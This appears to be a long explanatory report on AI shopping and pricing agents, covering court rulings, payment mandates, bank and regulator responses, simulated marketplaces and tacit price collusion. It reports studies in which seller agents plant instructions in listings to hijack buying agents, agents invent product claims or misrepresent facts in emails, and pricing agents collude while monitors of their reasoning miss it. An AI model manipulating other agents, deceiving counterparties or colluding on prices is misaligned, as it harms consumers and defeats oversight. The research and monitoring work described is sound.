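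In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found users' permission insufficient without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reported that the court lifted the order in August because the shopper was the one accessing Amazon, and that the ruling also covered the Californian claim.

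In the August ruling, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. Canopy Management, an agency that advises Amazon sellers, points out that the judges stressed they were ruling on this record and not building a legal framework for agents. The judges added in a footnote that the ruling does not affect Amazon's ability to control agents through its terms of service. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, the court also said there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for such agents.

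For now, American anti-hacking law probably won't force a shopping agent to identify itself when it acts for a logged-in customer. Shops may be able to enforce their own terms. They could also encourage agent providers to identify their agents, for instance by declining fewer orders from agents that sign their requests, but Amazon's terms discourage identification.

### A signed mandate for running shoes

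Identifying the agent does not show what its principal asked for. A mandate is a signed record of what the principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent both use mandates. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent together, and Greenwood describes it as a tamper-proof record of the consumer's instructions.

1. A shopper types "running shoes under $100" and leaves the agent to it.
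2. The agent's software turns the request into fields, such as the type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The shopper confirms them, and a key on the shopper's phone signs the mandate.
3. The agent searches and picks a $94 pair. The shop signs the contents of the basket, so that it cannot change the item or the price afterwards.
4. Software compares the basket with the mandate. A shopper who was still present could sign the basket too, but here the earlier mandate has to be enough.
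5. The payment request goes to the bank with evidence of the authorisation, and the parties keep their signed records in case of a dispute.

| Question in a later dispute | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| Did the shopper allow up to $100? | Yes, unless someone else was using the phone |
| Did the agent stay under the limit? | Yes for the shoes; with $9 delivery the total is $103, so the answer depends on what the limit covered |
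| Are they running shoes? | The shop listed them as running shoes |
| Are they the right size? | Only if the mandate included a size |
| Is the shop genuine? | No evidence either way |
| Did anyone manipulate the agent's choice? | No evidence either way |
| Did the shoes arrive? | No evidence either way |

Suppose the agent bought the $94 pair and passed over a better one at $70. A seller may have planted text on a product page to steer it, or the agent provider may earn more commission on the $94 pair. Six large banks warned in September that commissions, and even the provider's computing costs, could influence which products an agent puts first, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). In either case, every signature would be valid and the price would be under $100. To find the cause, an investigator would need the agent provider's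 logs, which contain the pages the agent read and the alternatives it rejected.

The second step can also go wrong. If the software turns "running shoes" into "footwear", a hurried shopper may well confirm it, and the mandate then covers hiking boots. Matt Robb's "always allow" permission for Muse went wrong in a similar way. A signature on it would only have made it harder for him to object.

Published security tests have found weaknesses outside the cryptography. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, for example, describes a validly signed payment to an attacker. In Riskified's test, the payment worked as designed, but the shop had too little data to notice that something was wrong. Experiments in simulated markets have also shown that sellers can manipulate buying agents.

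Fake shops are another gap. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reported that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found websites imitating established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results. A mandate to buy running shoes for under $100 would permit a $94 payment to one of these sites. The magazine argues that most of the new protocols do much more to help sellers trust buyers than to help buyers trust sellers.

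### Single-use tokens with limits

A token is a number that stands in for the real card number. The company that issues it can restrict it to one agent, one shop, a maximum amount and a short period. If the shopper's token works only once, for at most $100, a thief who copies it after the purchase can't use it, and a manipulated agent can lose at most $100. These limits reduce the damage even if nobody detects the theft or manipulation. A price floor, which could have prevented Muse's $100 error, works in a similar way.

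The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. Twenty tokens of $100 expose the shopper to a loss of $2,000, and if the agent can request new tokens by itself, the total is effectively unlimited. Tokens also protect the shopper only if the agent uses them. The dangers listed by the six banks included agents that ask customers for their card details and type them straight into websites, according to TimesLIVE's *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026).

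### When the shopper disputes the purchase

A shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing will often have to pay for it. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat such a purchase as authorised because the customer gave the agent permission. The November 2026 article named American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The article's main expert, Aaron Painter, runs an identity-verification company.

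If the cardholder denies making the purchase, the merchant is more exposed. Greenwood writes that nobody has settled whether it is enough for the merchant to show that it delivered what it advertised, or whether it must show that the customer consented to the agent's purchase. A mandate helps show consent, but only if the agent, the merchant and the payment firms all use a compatible system. Greenwood notes that merchants could be left without this record when neither Google nor Mastercard is involved.

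These rules also make chargebacks a worse signal. A shopper who is annoyed with the running shoes an agent chose may tell the bank "I never ordered these", and the fraud model then learns to treat a genuine order as theft. A shopper who knows the bank will refuse may return the shoes or keep them, so the agent's mistake doesn't appear in the chargeback data. Shops and agent providers that want to find bad purchases should probably look at returns as well. If people send back 20% of the running shoes they choose themselves and 30% of those an agent chose, the agent may be choosing badly, even if no single return proves it. However, refund claims can also include false evidence, and Ravelin found that two-thirds of merchants had already seen AI-generated evidence in them.

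### The banks' warning and the FCA's questions

On 22 September 2026, six banks (Bank of America and Capital One from the United States; NatWest from Britain; ING from the Netherlands; Commonwealth Bank of Australia; and ASB Bank from New Zealand) published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. They warned that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they want shops and payment firms to know when an agent is involved, and a record of the customer's request, the authority granted, and the events before and after payment. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint that disputes do not currently involve all the relevant parties. The agent provider is the obvious party to add because it has the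 best evidence.

The banks propose that liability should reflect where risks and errors enter the transaction. Applying this requires finding out where the error entered, and there may be more than one source. If the shopper worded the request loosely, a seller planted misleading text and the agent acted on it, all three contributed. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The banks plan a second paper on how to put them into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

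The banks have their own interests here. They handle disputes, and they could lose business if AI companies push customers towards particular digital wallets, a practice their paper criticises. The audit record would also give them much more information about what customers want to buy than a card payment does now, though their paper proposes that each company should see only the data it needs and that any further use should require the customer's consent.

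No agent maker or card network appears to have replied to the banks in public, though the networks accept much of the banks' diagnosis. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* concedes that the traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when agents act for users. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body that the major card networks own, published a draft framework for agent payments. It focuses on how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase, particularly when the consumer's intent has to hold over time. Pizzolato (2026) observed in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology. At least one of the six banks, ING, was moving ahead too and has completed a live agent payment with Mastercard and the payment processor Worldline.

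The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Far more of them believed that agents were already buying on their sites than felt they had the standards or guidance to act.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, responded in November 2026 mostly by raising questions for firms, according to The Paypers. It asked them to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

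A bank that receives a signed agent identity and a mandate can answer some of these questions for an individual payment. If an unidentified agent uses an ordinary card number, the bank may not know that the questions apply. The FCA holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible even when another company supplied the AI system. It expects them to understand how much autonomy the system has and how to control it in real time. It also warned technology companies that their agents may need authorisation if they provide payment services or arrange credit. The FCA plans to bring firms, policymakers and technology providers together for an "Agentic Policy Sprint".

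## A simulated marketplace with hundreds of agents

A bank learns of a purchase only after the agent has chosen what to buy. A marketplace operator may also have records of every buyer's and seller's searches, messages and rejected offers. Companies rarely publish such records, so researchers build simulated markets in which they can log everything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft released in October 2025, in which agents represent both the buyer and the seller in every trade.

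### How the market works

The larger version has 100 agents that buy for customers and 300 that sell for businesses. The smaller one has 33 buying agents and 99 selling agents. The customers want either Mexican food or a contractor for work on their home. Each customer asks for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses.

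To make a purchase, the customer's agent first searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions. It sends some of them text messages to ask about the menu, prices and extras. A business's agent can reply with an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent fetches new messages when it chooses to, and buys by sending a payment that names the proposal it accepts.

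The researchers score each purchase by what the customer gains. A complete order is worth twice the average price of its items, and an incomplete one is worth nothing. If tacos and a drink cost $20 on average, the complete order is worth $40. If the agent pays $18 at a restaurant with the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer gains $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $18. The gain is *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of a complete order, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 for a complete order and 0 otherwise. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all purchases.

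### How well the agents chose

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, several models came close to the best possible total. Agents that had to search on their own did worse, although the commercial models still beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the extras.

The researchers then varied how many search results an agent received, and every model did worse with more results. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own article on the project, gives the best possible total for the 100 customers as about $2,200.

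| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 to $1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |

The figure for GPT-5 is a range because the $1,400 given in the article doesn't match the 44% fall reported in the paper. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may understate what it could do.

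Reading more options did not help agents much. Most models contacted only a few businesses. Gemini contacted over a hundred, and its results still got worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to message businesses that are a poor fit for the customer, and one of those may be the first to reply with an offer.

The agents rarely waited for a second offer. Every model that could complete purchases reliably accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal in 93% of cases and the third in 7%. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest gap they report, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, was 4.5-fold. These ratios are imprecise because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model and market, so the 7% may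 be a single choice. Replying first was still clearly an advantage, and in such a market a restaurant gains more from a faster reply than from a lower price.

The researchers also let businesses use their own descriptions to manipulate the buying agents. They tested an honest control and five manipulation strategies: fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, planted instructions to the buying agent, and a stronger version of those instructions framed as an emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything, and GPT-4.1 resisted well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly vulnerable to the emergency version. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, often sent every payment to the manipulator when a description contained planted instructions. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity.

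### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the latest agents still accept the first proposal. Related tests suggest that the problem partly remains. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up from 2026, found that leading models usually complete a negotiation but often accept a poor deal or a bad meeting time. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but did not fix the problem.

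Smaller models do worse, though training can improve their results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that scheduled a meeting in 92% of games. But in 63% of games the user got nothing of value, because the model accepted the offered slot without comparing it with others. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller agent picked the buyer with a slightly higher opening bid and never approached the other two. It captured 1.5% of the possible gain, compared with 84.7% after training.

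List order seems to matter less than the order in which offers arrive, at least for capable models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small models chose the first one listed in 88–100% of cases, while the rest mostly compared the hotels. The leading models in Bansal and colleagues' test with three identical businesses also had no strong preference for any list position.

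Strong buyers can still fall back on list order when the listings contain nothing useful for choosing. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real data tools, programs that fetch information such as the price or rating of an Amazon product. Ten seller agents, instructed only to get chosen more often, rewrote their tools' descriptions over repeated rounds. The buyers were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which tools could answer each one.

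Sellers on all five models added claims to their tool descriptions that the tools could not fulfil. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. Sellers on the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then chose the first tool in a shuffled list 61–79% of the time, and their success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what random choice would give.

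Sellers in Magentic Marketplace never learn from earlier sales. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car rental market in which they do. Assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day while the sellers' behaviour was fixed, but only $8.70 once sellers could change their prices and fees. A test in which sellers can't adapt may therefore overstate how much agents save people.

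### What an operator's records could reveal

Bansal and colleagues measured how agents behave but did not test a monitor. Nobody knows the catch rate or the false-positive rate of the checks below in a market like theirs.

An operator can check a listing for false claims if it has something to compare the listing with. In the tool markets, the platform runs the tools and could publish which fields each one actually returns. Tang and colleagues also counted claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence. By the end, descriptions on Amazon contained an average of 4.7 such claims with Gemini 3.8 Flash and at most 0.8 with any other model. Within three rewrites, the count exceeded any seen in the mild markets, and it did so no later than the round in which buyers' success began to fall. Crossing that threshold could serve as an early warning, but the evidence comes from four markets with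 one seller model, and the researchers found the threshold after the fact.

A restaurant platform has no comparable record of whether a terrace exists, so it has to rely on complaints, which are a poor substitute. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, model an operator in this position and assume that customers complain less about sellers they trust. Suppose 2% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, and 20% of misled customers complain about a new seller but only 5% about a trusted one. If a new seller misleads a third of its customers, 8% of all its customers complain. If a trusted seller does the same, only 3% complain, barely more than the 2% for an honest seller. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to the expected error rate and penalize the excess more heavily for sellers with better reputations. This policy performed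 best of those they simulated, but the operator has to guess how much trust suppresses complaints.

Telling agents to be honest is an unreliable alternative. Yang and colleagues' sellers were told to be honest, but under pressure to beat a rival they still invented product features in 63–80% of listings. In Tang and colleagues' market, however, one sentence asking for accuracy was enough to make Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration mild. Tang and colleagues' sellers had a real record of what their product did, whereas Yang and colleagues' sellers saw only some of the product's features, which may have led them to make up the rest.

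Another option is to let sellers back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer can win by proving the claim false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation run on GPT-4o. Sellers misstated quality when ratings were the only check on them, and did so less once deposits were available. With deposits, the buyer rather than the operator has to detect the false claim.

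Planted instructions should be easier to find than false claims, because the operator hosts the text and an ordinary restaurant has no reason to write instructions for software. The operator could also test a suspicious listing by giving a buying agent the same options with and without the suspect passage and checking whether its choice changes. A passage that contains no information about the food but makes the agent choose that restaurant is strong evidence of manipulation. The operator would have to repeat the test on several models, since text that controls GPT-4o may not affect Claude Sonnet 4.5.

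A sudden flow of payments from many unrelated buyers to one seller can mean an attack has succeeded, as it did with the vulnerable models, but a fast reply or a good product can have the same effect. In Tang and colleagues' Amazon market, the most capable tool received about 63% of choices under honest descriptions and 11% after the worst exaggeration. An operator watching for concentration there would have raised the alarm while the market was working, but not after it broke down. Differences between buyers are ambiguous too. In one market with mild exaggeration, the same tool received 90% of Claude Opus 5's choices and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A sharp change in a seller's share just after it edits its listing is probably a better signal than a high share.

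Hasty choices are the easiest to measure. In Magentic Marketplace, agents have to fetch their messages, so the log records which proposals an agent had received before it paid. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 orders the agent paid after fetching a single proposal, and that in 200 of those an equivalent proposal costing $3 less arrived within a minute. Customers would have overpaid by $600 in total. The operator could prevent much of this without a monitor by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order, though some customers would object to the wait.

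The closest thing to a tested monitor with complete records comes from a different simulation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. A model first labelled each email. A program then compared the email's factual claims with the simulator's log, and a second model looked for deceptive intent in a summary of the sender's reasoning. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements. Many of the false statements were about payments, and an operator that handles the money could check those in the same way.

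The monitor still missed some cases. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other models, the rate was 11.5% and 10.4%, often because a model had failed to pick out a claim that the program could have checked. In a sample of 50 emails, all three models found less than a human reader did. Another 69 emails looked harmless, but summaries of the sender's reasoning showed that it knew it was misrepresenting something. A marketplace operator without those summaries would have missed these emails.

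### Bad deals that nobody reports

A customer may complain if a restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, but one who gets the right food for $20 won't know to complain that the next proposal would have been $15. Only the operator has a record of the cheaper offer, which the agent may never have read.

People also fail to notice when they have the weaker agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings without approving any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

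For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. Someone who sold one item and bought another through Haiku was about $5 worse off, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is small and consists of colleagues, but unlike real customers, they could compare the outcomes side by side.

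An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), also found that larger models bargain better. In that study the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two mattered about equally.

This is consistent with Li and colleagues finding no evidence that stronger models exploit weaker ones, because they looked for false claims, manipulation, collusion and threats, and an agent can win a better price without any of these. A monitor that reads messages for misconduct would find nothing wrong with the sale of the bike. The price gap appears only when someone compares prices for the same item. Anthropic could do that because it ran the market four times. A real operator sees each second-hand bike sold once, so it would have to compare prices for standard goods, such as new headphones, and know which model each buyer was using.

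### What the operator stands to gain

An operator that finds such a gap may have little reason to report it. In Kireyev's test, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same sets of hotels. A booking site that takes 15% would earn $37 from the first and $59 from the second. The site also decides the order of the list, so it could sell nearly every booking made by the five models that pick whatever comes first to the highest bidder. In a market where the first proposal wins, an operator could similarly charge businesses for faster delivery of their messages.

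Operators have some reason to keep buyers' agents from choosing badly, because customers may leave if their orders keep going wrong, but this applies mostly to failures that customers notice. To detect overpayment, an outsider would need records of the rejected offers as well as the completed sales, and the operator can choose not to keep records of rejected offers. An agent provider could run the same request in several marketplaces and compare the results, but, like the operator, it may earn a commission on the sale.

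## Pricing agents: reading their prices and their reasoning

In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, buying agents overpaid because they missed cheaper offers. If the sellers' pricing agents collude tacitly, there may be no cheaper offers to find. Two petrol stations on the same road can collude tacitly by watching each other's signs. If each expects the other to match a price cut within the hour, neither gains much by cutting, so both keep their prices high even though the owners have never spoken.

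### Why competition law rarely reaches it

Competition law mostly forbids rivals to agree on prices, so investigators look for emails, meetings and other signs of contact. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain why authorities don't target high prices directly. It is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, and when people coordinate silently, the rules they follow exist only in their heads. In most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own therefore breaks no competition statute, even if prices rise. The firm faces more legal risk if its rivals use the same software and the supplier pools their data, because the supplier may then be coordinating them. RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents, faced more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 alleging that it had let owners coordinate.

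Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, argue that the law has tolerated tacit collusion largely because people are bad at it. Rivals who cannot talk have to settle on one of many possible prices above the competitive level, then resist undercutting each other. If agents can do this reliably, the case for tolerating tacit collusion is much weaker. California lawmakers recently responded with a law that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

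### The standard pricing game

Most experiments on pricing agents use the same game. Two or three firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and every firm has an agent that sets its price in each of 300 rounds. After every round, an agent typically learns all the prices and its own sales and profit. It doesn't know the demand formula and can't message its rivals.

Demand shifts smoothly with price, so a firm that is slightly cheaper gains some customers but not all of them. With two firms charging *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

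*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 at the end accounts for customers who buy from neither firm.

The competitive price is the one at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone. With two firms, it is about $1.47, and each firm earns $22.30 a round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 a round from each. With three firms, the competitive price is about $1.37 and the monopoly price is about $2.00.

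High prices are hard to sustain because each firm is tempted to undercut the other. If both charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.65, that firm's profit rises to about $41 for the round and its rival's falls below $20. An agent that considers only the next round will cut its price, but an agent that expects its rival to respond may keep its price high.

Researchers measure the outcome with a collusion index:

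(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

When Riemer and colleagues told two agents running on a small DeepSeek model to maximise profit, each earned an average of $27.36 a round. The index is therefore (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44, or a little under half of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

The index measures profit, so it can be a misleading guide to prices. If both firms charge $1.60, the index is 0.43, although the price has moved only 28% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both charge $2.50, they lose so many customers that the index is about −0.55, even though shoppers are worse off than under a monopoly.

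### How language models play

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the two-firm game with GPT-4 agents, which they told to maximise long-run profit. In one set of instructions they added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and in the other that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither set mentioned collusion. Over 21 runs each, both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, the researchers found that their results still held with GPT-5.2.

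How far prices rise depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the instructions about profitability and in 29% of runs with the instructions about undercutting. A warning in the instructions reduced the overcharging but did not end it.

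In Riemer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had an index of 0.20 when told to maximise profit. When also told to avoid collusion, it priced almost exactly at the competitive level. But the same instruction raised the small DeepSeek model's average price from $1.67 to $1.90. That model's index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, so the index alone would wrongly suggest an improvement. A firm that wants to rely on such an instruction should test it on the model it uses.

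Asking an agent whether it will collude is a weak check. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and it replied that it would not. A merchant could believe this answer in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. Fish and colleagues also quote Daniel Glad, an American antitrust official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

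### Screens that read prices and bids

A screen is a statistical test for patterns in market data that collusion tends to produce. Authorities can use it to decide where to investigate, but all the usual patterns can also have innocent causes.

| Pattern | How collusion could cause it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually steady prices | No firm wants to start a price war | Steady costs; fixed price lists |
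| Prices that move together | Rivals match one another | A shared cost, such as crude oil; software that reacts to the same news |
| Margins above a benchmark | No firm undercuts | Costs the authority doesn't know about; a better product; a shortage |
| Losing bids far above the winning one | The losers bid only for show | The losers were busy and didn't much want the job |

Parallel price movement is weak evidence of collusion, even in the laboratory. In Garra's experiment, the two agents' average prices tended to be high or low together, including in many runs that stayed close to the competitive level. Agents can also charge high prices without closely following each other's changes. In Fish and colleagues' high-priced runs, an agent charged only about 1 cent more when its rival's previous price had been 10 cents higher.

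A margin screen needs a benchmark, but in a real market nobody knows the demand formula, and a small error about costs can change the result. In the two-firm game, a price of $1.65 gives an index of 0.58 if the product costs $1.00, but it is the competitive price if the product costs $1.20. An authority that overlooked a 20-cent delivery charge could therefore mistake competitive pricing for substantial overcharging.

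German petrol stations provide the best-known evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The software did not use language models. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They classified a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

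Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others anyway, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, assuming that headquarters often helped with the cost. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, report that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. These figures replace the 9% and 28% in an earlier working paper by Assad.

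A 15% higher margin raises the price by less than 15%. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre, the increase is 1.2 cents, which few drivers would notice.

Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. They found no increase at stations with no local rivals. Those stations should have benefited too if the software raised margins without weakening competition, for instance by better predicting when drivers will pay more. Where every station in a market had adopted it, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but not a price rise. Tacit collusion fits this evidence better than the innocent explanations do, though Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

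The study was possible because Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices. Clark and Ershov point out that the same disclosure lets pricing software track every rival's prices. A regulator that publishes prices for anyone to screen may therefore make collusion easier to sustain. It could avoid this by collecting the data without publishing it immediately.

Authorities also screen bids for public contracts. In 2017, the CMA released free software that public buyers could run on the tenders they received. It looked for suspicious prices, unusual numbers of bidders and signs that rival bids had the same author. Shared authorship can be innocent, since two firms may hire the same consultant. Screens that measure only price levels can miss collusion, according to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), because each agent's bids can look competitive even when they are correlated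 with other agents' bids.

### Comparing what agents write with what they do

Language models produce reasoning traces, a source of evidence that petrol pricing software didn't offer. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether these traces match the agents' behaviour. They state in the subtitle that monitoring the traces "cannot" detect collusion.

Nine models played the two-firm game and eight of them also played the three-firm game, with the same model playing every firm. The models were told to maximise long-run profit, and in some runs they were also reminded that lower prices may attract customers. Each model completed six to ten runs of each game it played.

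For the two-firm game, a separate model read every reasoning trace and listed the causal claims in it. If an agent wrote "a lower price will bring me more customers", the reader model recorded a link from the agent's price to its sales. Lee and Park kept each link that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds and drew them as a graph. They checked the reader model by hand on 40 traces. The model found 93% of the real claims, and 87% of those it listed were correct.

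They drew a second graph from the agents' behaviour. If adding the rival's past prices improved a prediction based on the agent's own past prices, they drew a link from the rival's price to the agent's. They used a second statistical method to look for links that this test might miss.

They called the agreement between the two graphs structural faithfulness. Suppose the reasoning graph links price to sales, price to profit and the rival's price to the agent's own, while the behaviour graph has the first two links and one from sales to profit. The graphs share two of four distinct links, an overlap of 0.5. The final score also depends on whether the shared links point the same way, and a perfect match scores 1.

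The other measure, intent faithfulness, compares an agent's stated attitude with its prices. Lee and Park used keywords to sort each trace into competitive, cooperative or neutral. They called a price competitive if it was clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if clearly above and neutral if about the same. They then compared each category's share of the traces with its share of the prices. The resulting gap runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap.

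Lee and Park calculated their two-firm collusion scores using benchmark profits that are too low, so competitive pricing would score about 0.30 on their scale instead of 0. The table below converts their two-firm averages to the correct scale, which doesn't change the ranking of the models.

| Model | Collusion index, two firms (corrected) | Collusion index, three firms | Structural faithfulness, two firms | Intent gap, two firms |
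|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.70 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −1.38 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.67 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

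Sonnet 4.5 colluded most. Its stated intent matched its prices well, but its stated links matched its behaviour poorly. GPT-5's stated links matched its behaviour best, and it also priced above the competitive level. The small open models mostly undercut one another until they earned less than competing firms should, and some sold below cost. Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and structural faithfulness (how well a model's stated links match its behaviour), though with nine models they could have detected only a very strong one.

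Sonnet's structural score may be poor partly because it colluded successfully. In a representative three-firm run, it settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, a statistical test has little variation to analyze, even if each agent is watching the others. In another run that Lee and Park describe, Sonnet's traces mentioned every rival, but the prices showed only one of the six possible links between firms.

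The intent measure has a similar weakness. It counts two agents that both charge $1.92 round after round as neutral, not cooperative, because neither charges more than the other. The measure also compares totals rather than individual rounds, so an agent could write about cooperation in one half of the game, act on it in the other half and still get a perfect score.

### Whether reading the reasoning can work

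"Cannot" is too strong, because Lee and Park measured whether traces are faithful but didn't build a monitor that reads a trace and decides whether the agent is colluding, so they have no catch rate or false-positive rate. They concede that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone, but they object that nothing would prompt the regulator to look, since the traces show no structural anomaly. That objection matters only if the regulator chooses whom to investigate by looking for unfaithful reasoning. A regulator that searched for cooperative plans might have flagged Sonnet 4.5. The search would have raised no false alarms on the six open models, because none of their traces contained cooperative language. It is unclear how well it would have worked on GPT-5, as Lee and Park don't report how often each model used such language.

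Fish and colleagues have better evidence that the written reasoning affects prices. They rewound finished games to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by 3.8 cents. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

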